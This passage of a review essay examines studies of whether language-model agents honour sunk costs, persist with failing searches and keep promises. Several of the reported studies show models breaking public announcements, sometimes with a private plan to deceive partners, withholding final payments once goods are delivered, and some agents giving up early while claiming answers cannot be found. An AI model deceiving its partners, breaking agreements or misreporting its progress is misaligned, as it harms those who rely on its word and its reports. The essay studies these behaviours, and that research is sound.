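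In a second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first choice alone. When the chosen division had done badly and the vice president wanted to put more money into it, the model agreed in none of 500 trials. But it agreed in only 28 of 500 trials when the division was recovering, so it may have had a general tendency to reject reinvestment.

### Committees and personal troubles

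The same model behaved very differently when Barkett and colleagues had two copies of it exchange three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly since the first investment. The pair escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one copy was the vice president and the other only gave advice, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when they were peers who had to decide together.

If this result holds up, it weakens the hope that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. But the average allocations reported for the two groups look like a copying error. Barkett and colleagues report that the peers gave an average of 99.2% of the money to one division, Consumer Products, and that the other pairs gave it 46.2%. These numbers are identical to the escalation rates. They also don't fit the reported overall average of 48.7%, since two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would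 give about 73%. It is therefore unclear how much money the peers put into the failing division.

The result also doesn't show why the peers persisted. Two agents that try to agree with each other may stick to the plan they already share, even if they give no weight to the first $10 million. To find out, we would need pairs of peers who faced the same two divisions but had no earlier investment.

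In the last study, the model played a vice president under heavy personal pressure. The character had championed one division for more than 20 years, while it declined and a rival division gained momentum. They were going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, worried about losing their job and held stock options tied to the failing division. Asked to divide $50 million, the model gave that division 68.95% on average, and at least 60% in 97% of trials.

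The stock options give the character a forward-looking reason to support the division, and a new employee with the same options would have that reason too. The character is like the manager whose bonus depends on keeping a failing factory open. A model that spends its employer's money to protect its character's wealth is worrying, but that is a conflict of interest, not a sunk-cost effect.

The prompt also asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, which may have suggested how it was supposed to act. Since every trial included the 20 years of history, the study can't show how much difference the history made. Barkett and colleagues could have tested this by keeping the options and making the vice president a newcomer, or by keeping the history and removing the options.

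At least about half of the 2,000 trials ended in one of just two answers, so the trials don't amount to 2,000 separate judgments. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the highest answer were both 83.60%.

### The same choice with and without the money

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) had gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, decide whether to continue a project with poor prospects. The project description either included or omitted a sentence about what had already been invested.

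Bose ran this comparison under 12 sets of conditions. The prompts either named the psychological effect under study or presented the choice as a routine task. They used either textbook scenarios or invented projects. Bose gave the model no personality, a warm and cooperative one, or a skeptical and independent one.

The sunk-cost effect was zero in nine of the 12 cases. In the other three it was less than two percentage points, or at most three answers in 160. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points. Taken at face value, the result means that a prepaid ticket would not work as a commitment device for this model.

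However, the prompts say that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. A model that accepts this will stop whether or not anyone has spent money, so the prompts can't reveal a difference. With a λ of 0.25, the firm in our numerical example finishes the project when finishing loses 10 but would stop when it loses 20. Someone who tested the firm only with losses of 20 would find no sunk-cost effect and might wrongly conclude that its λ was zero. To measure λ, a researcher has to vary the loss from finishing and see where the agent switches to stopping.

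Another of Bose's experiments tested anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number just mentioned. The number had no effect on the model's typical answer when the question was about general knowledge, but when the question was about something invented, the model gave almost exactly that number as its answer. This suggests that a past investment might also affect the model's choice only when the prompt doesn't already settle which option is better.

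The comparison with people is also loose, because the figure of 35 points comes from earlier studies with different questions. Stating the cost of continuing reduces the effect in people too, so people who read Bose's prompts might well show a smaller effect. The personalities were not very relevant either, since being warm or skeptical has little to do with hating waste.

Bose tested sunk costs on only one model but cites a broader study, Pagliaro's *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared eight models on 11 biases. Bose reports that all eight showed weak or negligible sunk-cost effects. Pagliaro also found that, for most of the biases, prompt wording added more uncertainty than random variation in the answers did. This is a good reason not to rely on thousands of repetitions of a single prompt, whether they show a large effect or none.

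### Newer models and a fishing game

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found the opposite tendency. Seven models answered questions about six biases, with different limits on how much they could reason first. On average, every model leaned away from escalation of commitment, and more reasoning made no reliable difference. But each bias had only five questions, the same for every model, so the models' agreement may reflect the questions more than the models themselves.

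Models can be much more persistent when they have to act repeatedly. In one experiment in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models played a text version of a fishing game that psychologists designed to study sunk costs. In each of 300 rounds, the player chooses between different amounts of crab, octopus and fish and adds one to a net. A full net scores a point. The net can hold only one kind of animal, so a player who switches loses everything in it.

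Suppose a net holds 33 and already contains 20 crab. If the offers of crab fall to 2 a round and the offers of fish jump to 6, filling the net with crab will take seven more rounds, while starting again with fish will take six. A player who wants to score as often as possible should empty the net and switch, as long as the offers stay the same.

The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player would score 0. People averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and Qwen3 32B 2.67, and neither model differed significantly from people. GPT-5 was more persistent, at 4.55, and filled about two fewer nets than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 games and switched only once in each of the other 10.

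The models may have stayed too long because they tend to repeat their previous answer, not because they were honoring sunk costs. In another game in the same study, players chose which potion to try to make and had no half-full net to lose, yet GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated their choices far more often than people did. A better test would start some games with a net that was already half full. If the model gave up that net more readily than one it had half-filled itself, that would be evidence that its own past effort mattered.

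Still, the game shows that a model can pass a written test yet persist too long elsewhere. The player isn't told that stopping is better and has to notice when the offers have changed enough to make switching worthwhile.

### When the model knows the textbook answer

A language model's training data probably includes many discussions of the sunk cost fallacy, and may include the same experiments that researchers use to test the model. Barkett and colleagues even kept their story set in 1967 and 1972, a few years before Staw published his experiment. If a model recognizes the question, its answer may reflect only what textbooks recommend.

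Bose found that mentioning an experiment in the prompt can change a model's behavior. In Solomon Asch's study of conformity, people judged the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and about a third of them went along with the group. In Bose's version, gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine, but it conformed in 83.3% of trials when the prompt said that the task was a replication of Asch's experiment. In some of the trials where it conformed, the model stated the correct length before giving the group's answer.

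Naming the experiment had no such effect on the model's sunk-cost answers. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just acting like a typical participant, who would have been more likely to continue with the project. But the model may have already recognized the fallacy in the unnamed version, in which case the name would have added nothing. Inventing new projects doesn't solve this problem, because a story about a failing project and the money already spent on it is familiar whatever the project is.

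Scenarios in which the familiar answer is wrong can help separate reasoning about the details from stereotyped answers. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) used ten such scenarios for each of eight other biases. The four models tested passed between 79% and 88% of the scenarios about loss aversion, but only 8% to 18% of those about anchoring. We therefore can't infer much about how a model will do on one bias from how well it does on another.

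A sunk-cost scenario could include the usual details of a cautionary tale, such as an angry board, a rival with a better product and a manager who can't let go, but make finishing the better choice. For example, finishing might cost only 30 more and bring in 40. A model that compares these figures will finish, while one that has only learned to treat past spending as a reason to stop may quit. Bose's scenarios can't distinguish these models, because stopping is always the better choice in them.

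A model that quits such a project because money has already gone into it also breaks the forward-looking rule. It has, in effect, a negative λ, meaning that past spending makes stopping more attractive. The seven models that leaned away from escalation may have done this, or they may have had good reasons to stop. We can't tell which from the direction of their answers alone.

A model that avoids the sunk cost fallacy only because it recognizes it can still help someone who describes a failing project and asks for advice, since it will probably tell them to ignore what they have spent. But an agent that has spent six hours on a faulty approach to a programming problem may never be asked such a question, and its instructions may not resemble a textbook example. Most of the models tested in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) were less likely to change strategy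 after a record of dead ends.

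## AI agents working through tasks of many steps

A language model works as an agent when a program carries out the actions it chooses, adds the results to its prompt and runs the model again to get the next action, sometimes hundreds of times. By the time the agent has to decide whether to change course, its context (the text it responds to) holds a long record of its own attempts. The model that Bose tested gave practically no weight to past spending in written scenarios, but in each scenario it had to give only a single answer, about a project it had never worked on.

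In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu gave agents a record of failed work and a problem still to solve. They didn't test Bose's model, so comparing the two studies can't show that any one model reasons well but acts badly.

### A record of failed searches

Xiao and Yu generated 200 small fictional worlds for this experiment. Each has at most a few dozen documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. The names and facts are invented, so a model can't answer from memory. One world asks which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory's delegation, which Dagny Hollman led. She left the observatory in 1951 to start an organization in Harrowgate, and the organization founded there that year was Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain of documents runs from the organizing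 committee through a person named Ilsa Kalvane to a firm named Meridian Analytics, and doesn't lead to the answer.

The agent can search the documents or open one in full, up to 12 times in total. In the main condition, it starts with a dead-end history. Xiao and Yu put ten steps along the useless chain in its context, presented as the agent's own, with the results that the search tool would really have returned. They then prompt the agent to continue from where it left off. The ten invented steps don't count towards the limit of 12.

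A long context can make a model perform worse regardless of its content. To control for this, Xiao and Yu also wrote a neutral history for each world, with ten steps in the same layout and within 5% of the same length, but about documents unrelated to the question. In a third condition, the agent started with no history. They counted an agent as having switched strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

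A safety filter on Claude Fable 5 blocked the invented histories, which left nine models. With no history, all nine switched in every world.

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% |
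| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% |

Eight of the nine models switched less often after a dead end than after a neutral history. The difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba.

Qwen3-Next's total fall splits into two parts:

100 − 23.5 = (100 − 87) + (87 − 23.5) = 13 + 63.5.

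Having any long history in the context accounts for 13 points of the drop, and that history being about a dead end accounts for the other 63.5. A researcher who compared only the dead-end history with no history would have attributed all 76.5 points to the failed work. For the other models, the neutral history made no difference, so their whole drop is due to the content of the dead-end history.

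Every model except Qwen3-Next still found the productive route in more than four out of five runs. But the measure counts an agent that wastes ten of its 12 actions before trying something else the same as one that changes course immediately, so some models may have delayed more than these figures show. There is also no sign that more capable models in a family are less affected, since Opus 5 lost more than twice as many points as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

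### Whose work was it?

In Ronayne and colleagues' experiment, people were three times as likely to keep a worse lottery ticket if they had worked for it. Xiao and Yu looked for a similar effect of ownership by giving agents a one-line summary of each of the ten dead-end steps. They told the agents either that this was their own work so far or that a previous assistant had left the notes.

The change of wording had no detectable effect on any model, and Xiao and Yu could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction for eight of the ten models tested. Qwen3-Next had the largest estimated difference, 8 points. It switched less after work described as someone else's, whereas an agent that cared about its own past effort would be expected to switch less after its own work. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056, before any correction for testing ten models).

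This is the most important control in the study. If the agents had stuck to the dead end because they had invested in it, telling them that someone else had made the investment should have made it easier to leave. The control isn't quite conclusive, because Olivola found that people also respond to other people's sunk costs. An agent that had learned this habit from human writing might treat both summaries alike.

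The summaries may also have removed the effect that the comparison was supposed to explain. For Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated difference between the two wordings was exactly zero, with the same margin of error as in the comparisons where every run switched. So these models probably switched every time after reading a summary, whoever had supposedly done the work. If so, Opus 5 was less willing to switch after a full transcript of ten failed steps but not after a list of them, and the comparison could not show whether ownership contributed to that reluctance.

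Relabeling is a weak test of ownership because the agent did none of the work in either version. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that language models often rate an action more favorably when the layout of the conversation implies that they took it. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and it shrank or vanished when the action really came from another model or a person. If persistence works the same way, a test that uses an invented history could miss the effect of ownership.

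Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version in which the agents did the work themselves. They rigged the search tool so that the first five searches favored the dead end, and then let it work normally. Many runs ended before the agent made a sixth search. In the runs that got that far, seven of the ten models switched between 78% and 86% of the time, Haiku 4.5 switched 49% of the time, and Qwen3-Next and MiniMax M2.5 nearly always did.

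The result for Qwen3-Next is surprising, since it was by far the most persistent model when it started with an invented history. But only 25 of its 200 runs reached a normal search, and those may have been the runs in which it was most inclined to explore, which is the same problem as with the keen and lukewarm mice. Opus 5's runs don't have this problem, because all but one reached a normal search. It switched in 85% of those, the same share as after the invented dead end. However, it had at most seven actions left instead of 12, so it had fewer chances to switch, and there was no neutral version of this test for comparison. The self-directed runs therefore give no sign that doing the work makes agents more attached to it, but they couldn't have shown a modest effect.

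### Sunk cost, imitation or misplaced trust

An agent with a sunk-cost weight λ would face a larger penalty for leaving the dead end the more steps it had taken. Xiao and Yu tested histories of two, five and ten steps. Qwen3-Next already switched much less often after two steps, while the other models' switching fell less or not at all as the history grew. This pattern doesn't fit well with a penalty five times as large after ten steps as after two, though a very high λ could tip most of Qwen3-Next's choices at two steps.

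Imitation is a simpler explanation. Language models learn to continue text, and after ten searches of one kind, another of the same kind is a likely continuation. *DeLoop* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents ran out of time mainly because they repeated earlier content. It also finds that loops continue even when the agent has summaries designed to preserve a record of its past actions, so forgetting can't be the whole cause.

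Agents can also repeat choices when they have nothing invested. Gaia Molinaro and colleagues, in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, had GPT-5.4 play their potion game through a web browser, as people do. It chose the same potion as in the previous round 84% of the time, compared with 54% for people. In at least half of its runs, it hardly ever got a recipe right. When the researchers let models see only the last 12 rounds, the models' choices of potion hardly changed, which suggests that even a short record is enough to sustain the habit.

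But imitation alone doesn't explain Xiao and Yu's main result. The neutral history was just as repetitive as the dead-end history, yet eight of the nine models abandoned its pattern every time. The ninth, Qwen3-Next, sometimes continued it, so imitation may account for some of its 13 points. The rest of the effect depends on what the earlier searches were about.

An agent could easily mistake the dead-end searches for progress, because the organizing committee is a reasonable place to look for an event's curator and the chain ends at an organization, which is the kind of answer the question asks for. The instruction to continue "from where you left off" also directs the agent back to the committee and Ilsa Kalvane, whereas after a neutral history the same instruction directs it to nothing useful. An agent that trusts a bad lead or follows an instruction too literally is making a mistake about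 the future, which it can do without giving any weight to the past.

Other studies suggest that this kind of mistake is common. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes agents that settle on one interpretation early and follow it for the rest of the run, with no visible sign that anything has gone wrong. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues asked five models to state their confidence at every step of difficult research questions. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs ended with the right answer. If you think your present approach has a 77% chance of working, you have little reason to look for another.

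In another experiment, Xiao and Yu had a user suggest a wrong answer, admit to being unsure and ask the agent to check. This cut the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 40 points, but their rates of switching after a dead end fell by only 3.6 and 5 points. Opus 5 wasn't misled by the suggestion, but its rate of switching fell by 15 points. The models most easily led by a user's hunch were therefore not the ones most affected by a record of failed work, although the two experiments measured different outcomes.

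Most of these models seem to have continued because they misplaced their trust in the earlier path, and the instruction to continue reinforced that trust. Imitation also seems to explain some of Qwen3-Next's behavior. All of the study's results can be explained without a λ above zero.

### Half-full nets

The fishing game from the previous section tests agents on investments they have made themselves. The researchers calculated the value of switching by working through the possible future offers, so their measure of persistence, the "indifference point", accounts for the forward-looking reason to keep a nearly full net. An ideal player scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched too rarely for a score to be calculated.

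The study also tested Centaur, a model trained on a large amount of data from psychology experiments to predict human choices. Centaur didn't reproduce the human tendency to persist. Its indifference point was −1.68, meaning that it switched even when staying was better. It also filled only about 20 nets, while people filled about 39.

| | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
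|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people and GPT-5 was much more persistent, yet GPT-5 filled more nets. One reason is that Qwen3 32B more often picked the wrong animal when it did switch. An agent's performance therefore depends on more than its persistence, and making it less persistent would help little if it then switched to something worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to people on all three measures, but Molinaro and colleagues warn that the original data were public, so the model may have been trained on them.

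GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may still have kept their nets only because they tend to repeat their choices, as they did in the potion game.

### From endless loops to early surrender

An agent that looks stubborn may be right to carry on, since changing course can mean giving up too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) sets a standard for agents that repair computer code, based on when the agent has enough evidence that a fault outside its control is blocking the repair. An agent is too persistent if it continues with fruitless attempts after that point, and it gives up too soon if it hands the job back before that point or when it could still have made the repair. This standard depends only on what the agent knows and can still do, so an agent that follows the forward-looking rule could meet it.

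Longer tasks produce both kinds of failure. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked agents to discover the hidden rules of three invented environments. In one, the agent breeds alien organisms to find out how they inherit their color, size and shell. DeepSeek-V3 got stuck on this task. For dozens of steps, it repeatedly crossed a blue organism with a white one, looked at the offspring and wrote a note almost identical to the last one. The 33 people who tried the tasks averaged 26.5 points, while the best of the five models, all now more than a year old, averaged 14.3.

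Luo and colleagues call this kind of failure "in-context locking", in which an agent becomes fixed on its early assumptions or habits. As evidence, they show that another model, GLM-4.5, became less and less uncertain about its next word as a run went on. One would expect this from a locked agent, but also from one that was learning the rules or writing its notes in a standard format. Some of the repetition may also have been filler, because one version of the tasks required agents to use a fixed number of steps.

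When the agents could stop at any time, some of them stopped very early. DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls in the genetics laboratory from about 71 to 12, and its score rose slightly. Qwen3-235B cut its calls from 99 to 25 in a puzzle about sequences of letters, and its score fell by more than 6 points. A model can therefore keep working without making progress under one set of rules and quit early under another, so it is hard to describe its persistence with a single number such as λ.

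GLM-4.5 did not reliably improve when it had more steps. It did better when the researchers cleared its context as it filled up and had it reread its own notes, which preserved what it had learned without the full transcript. This fits the hint in Xiao and Yu's results that a transcript of failed work hinders an agent more than a summary does. But clearing the context also left the agent with much less text to process, and that alone may explain the improvement.

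Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *PlanBench-XL* that agents often gave up. The agents had to answer questions about a retail business by finding the right tools among 1,665 and using them in the right order. Every question had an answer, and the prompt said so. Even so, GPT-5.4 declared that it couldn't find or verify the answer in 77% of its failures under normal conditions, and in 81% when the researchers had disabled some of the tools it needed.

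Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, kept searching without making decisive progress until the run ended in 91% of its failures under normal conditions. It averaged 58 turns per question and answered 52% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took about a third as many turns and answered 77% correctly.

Liu and colleagues also found that in over 70% of the failed runs of both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent made some progress, took a useless step and never made progress again. Before 78% of the useless steps in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. It tended to use whatever it had found most recently, and it had often found the helpful tool earlier. This neglect of older discoveries is nearly the reverse of honoring a sunk cost, even though the failures look like persistence with a failing approach. An agent honoring a sunk cost would go back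 to its older discoveries to make its earlier work count.

False information had a similar effect. When a broken tool returned a plausible but false value, GPT-5.4 used that value in a later step 56% of the time, and then continued on a route that could not work, for reasons that looked sound. When the tool returned an error message instead, the agents never used the message as data, though they sometimes kept looking for tools that would have come next.

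GPT-5.4 may not have lost much by giving up. In a further test with some tools disabled, Liu and colleagues told agents to keep exploring whenever they tried to finish without the right answer, up to five times per run. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points, which suggests that extra persistence does little for an agent that doesn't know where else to look.

*Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that gave up even faster. When a first experiment came out negative, the system concluded that the idea was infeasible and dropped it, although first experiments often fail because of a small error in the code. The paper attributes this to a lack of motivation, but a simpler explanation may be that the system drew too strong a conclusion from one result. These are one team's observations, not a controlled comparison, but the work already done on an idea seems to have had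 no influence on whether the system continued.

Research agents also often change course. Li and colleagues searched the records of their runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of runs on a set of hard web-search questions, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. When they checked 200 runs by hand, they found that this method had missed about a quarter of the changes, so the true number of changes is probably higher. This is some evidence against the worry that agents can't let go of a failing search, though an agent can change its search terms many times and still be pursuing the same mistaken idea.

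The agents changed course much less often in programming tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because an abandoned web search leaves nothing behind, whereas an abandoned program leaves altered files that the next attempt has to deal with. If so, the agents have an ordinary forward-looking reason to continue. A researcher comparing the two kinds of task could easily mistake the greater persistence in programming for a sunk-cost effect.

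### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Xiao and Yu's dead-end and neutral histories contained the same number of steps but gave the agent different information about the question. A test for a sunk-cost effect would need to give the agent the same information after different numbers of steps.

Suppose an agent pays a fee for each document it opens during a job. The researcher randomly sets the fee at 1 credit in some runs and 10 in others, and reveals it only after the document is open. The final score subtracts every credit spent. Each run pauses after four documents, when the agent has spent either 4 credits or 40. The documents it has read and the length of its transcript are the same in both cases. The researcher gives every agent the same remaining budget and tells it how much finishing will cost, how much finishing will earn, and that past fees have no bearing on future ones.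 The agent then decides whether to finish or stop.

The loss from finishing should vary between runs. An agent that weights its past spending by a λ of 0.25 will accept a loss of up to 1 after spending 4 credits and up to 10 after spending 40. An agent that accepts a loss of up to 5 in both cases is persistent but gives no weight to what it has spent. The fishing game doesn't distinguish between these two agents. Pausing every run at the same point also ensures that all agents reach the decision. With Qwen3-Next, only the most exploratory agents may have reached it.

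A few variations would test the other explanations. Some runs could have longer transcripts with the same total fees. In others, the agent could start without the facts about costs and returns, and receive them later. The explanations predict different results:

| Why the agent continues | Higher fees, same documents | Longer transcript, same fees | Agent learns the true prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
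| It gives weight to sunk costs | Continues more | No change | Still accepts some loss |
| It imitates its own record | No change | Continues more | Little change |
| It trusts a bad lead | No change | May continue more | Stops |

To test the effect of ownership, the researcher could pause an agent that had done the work itself and give an exact copy of its files and findings to a fresh agent, with a note saying that they were free. The fresh agent would then be like the person who found the opera ticket. Both agents should see the findings in the same format, since a summary may have less influence than a transcript. Finishing should be profitable in some runs, to catch agents that quit at any mention of past spending.

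The experiment shouldn't look like a textbook question either. The researcher could put the fees and the remaining costs in the status report the agent already receives after every step, where they would look like any other figures.

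## Whether language-model agents keep their promises

An agent can ignore sunk costs and still keep its promises, because a promise, unlike a sunk cost, gives someone else a claim on what the agent does. The experiments on persistence therefore don't show whether language models keep their promises. To test whether a promise changes what an agent does, we can make the same kind of comparison as with sunk costs and give the agent the same choice after different promises.

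### One announcement and one choice

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six well-known economic games. Each prompt explained the rules, stated what the model and the other players had publicly announced, and asked what the model would actually do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two possible actions, they took more than 70% of their opportunities to gain by doing so.

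In one of these games, the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs 2 and is worth 5 to whoever eats it, while an expensive one costs 8 and is worth 10. If five diners all order the cheap dish, each pays 2 and comes out 3 ahead. If one switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises from 10 to 16 and everyone pays 3.20. The one who switched comes out 6.80 ahead and the others only 1.80. If all five order the expensive dish, each comes out 2 ahead.

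The expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds only 1.20 to their share of the bill, whatever the others order. A diner who cares only about their own payoff will therefore order it, regardless of what they have announced. But all five would do better if they could trust one another to order the cheap dish.

The published rates for groups of three to five diners let us work out what each model ordered after each announcement:

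| Model | Ordered expensive after announcing cheap | Ordered expensive after announcing expensive | Announcements broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 15 of 24 |

GPT-5 ordered the expensive dish every time, so its announcement made no difference. Announcing the cheap dish made Claude 25 percentage points less likely to order the expensive one and Llama 25 points more likely. Llama broke the most announcements even though it ordered the cheap dish in 21 of 24 scenarios, because it did so even after announcing the expensive one. The rate of broken announcements is therefore a poor measure of selfishness. In this game, an agent that ignores its announcements breaks exactly half of them.

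Breaking an announced plan can even help everyone. In another game, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. Suppose the model has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each. If all three do as they announced, everyone gets nothing, but if the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives. The models took 72.9% of their opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of their opportunities to gain while harming it.

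Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases of broken announcements. In about half of them, the reasoning didn't mention the announcement. The model openly described its action as breaking a promise, or discussed the strategy behind it, in only 16%. They conclude that the models mostly maximize their payoff without reflecting on their promises. But the prompt had just stated the announcement and asked only for brief reasoning, so a model that didn't mention the announcement may have thought it irrelevant.

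A forward-looking agent would have reached the same conclusion. The researchers had assigned the announcements, and the other players were only mentioned in a line of the prompt, so nobody had relied on what the model said. There were no later rounds in which a damaged reputation could matter, and the researchers had told the model to maximize its own payout. These results show that a bare announcement does little to constrain most of the models, but a person might not feel bound by such an announcement either.

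### Ten rounds with the same partners

A second study gave the agents a reason to care about their reputations. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others, from 1 to 5. The agents received these ratings before the next round.

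Groups of only GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. Almost every time, the agent had already planned in private to announce one dish and order another. Most broken announcements were also planned in the other games where agents broke them at very high rates. But in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a small loss or everyone takes a large one, GPT-5.2 broke 29% of its announcements and had planned only 4.5% of those breaches. It may have changed its choice after seeing what the others announced.

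The procedure may have encouraged planned deceit. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ. The final prompt then repeated the private plan, and language models tend to stay consistent with their own earlier text.

Deceit persisted in some games and faded in others. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second. Its payoff stayed at about 2 because it kept ordering the expensive dish; it had mostly just stopped denying it. When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, or one GPT-5.2 agent with four Claude agents, the agents' trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 within a few rounds, although they were all still ordering the expensive dish.

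Another game gave players more room to cooperate. Each player has five tokens and can put some or all of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Claude and GPT-5.2 both went back on nearly all of their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. Claude's average payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, compared with the 7.50 each player gets if everyone contributes everything. GPT-5.2 finished at 5.03, almost the same as the 5 each player gets if nobody contributes.

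An agent can therefore build an excellent record of keeping its word by announcing only what it would have done anyway. Partners can use such a record to predict what the agent will do, but not to judge whether it would keep a promise that was no longer in its interest. Claude also kept every announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. A player who expects the others to make a full effort does best by doing the same, so keeping these announcements didn't require giving up any reward.

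Models also differ in how they treat announcements. Llama 4 Maverick tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would order it. Playing with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 per round, while they averaged 2.62. But when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than their partners. In all-Llama groups, the agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They earned almost the full cooperative payoff of 3 but gave one another nearly the lowest possible trust ratings.

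Reputation also helps less when partners change. Shi and colleagues cite *CoopEval* (2026), which found that cooperation based on repeated play deteriorates when agents face different partners.

### When the other side has already delivered

Parfit's hitchhiker has to decide whether to pay for a ride she has already had. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in a similar situation. A customer and a caterer have an 11-week contract in which weeks for payment alternate with weeks for delivery. The last payment is due after the last delivery, and nobody enforces the contract. Three models played each role in 180 prepared contracts. In the main comparison, the other party was a program that kept its side of the contract as long as the model did.

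GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the food. Its average payoff was 366, compared with 344 for a program that paid what it owed. A buyer that cared only about its own future payoff would do the same, since it has nothing more to gain from the caterer after the last delivery.

Suppliers broke contracts too. Claude Opus 5 did so in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. In one game, Claude delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. An agent that followed the forward-looking rule and cared only about profit would do the same, because Claude would keep the payments it had already received whether or not it continued to deliver.

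The models broke contracts that were easy to satisfy about as often as harder ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

However, the models were following instructions, since the basic prompt told them to maximize their own returns. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to break the contract first, or told them that the parties would deal with each other again, the rate of breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though this usually lowered the model's payoff. An agent's owner can make it much more reliable by adding a sentence or two to its instructions, but a caterer who can't see those instructions doesn't know whether the owner has done so.

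This experiment doesn't fully reproduce the hitchhiker case, because the program, unlike Parfit's driver, delivers without first predicting whether the customer will pay. An agent that follows functional decision theory might therefore withhold the last payment, while one that respects other people's claims would make it. To separate these motives, researchers would need a supplier that delivers only if it predicts that the model will pay, and none of these studies includes one.

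Economists' trust games also come close to testing whether agents keep promises, though they usually involve no promise. One player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that language models repaid this trust very differently from people when the game was repeated.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

Agents that won't keep a promise can still cooperate if something else enforces it. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's color, and one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. The players can promise to use their own chips for some of each other's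 steps, but nothing forces them to keep these promises.

Six models, most of them now well behind the leading ones, failed to keep 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 30B. Some failures may have been innocent, since a player can run out of chips.

In another version, the players agreed in advance which squares each would supply chips for, and a program then transferred them automatically. The pairs' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract.

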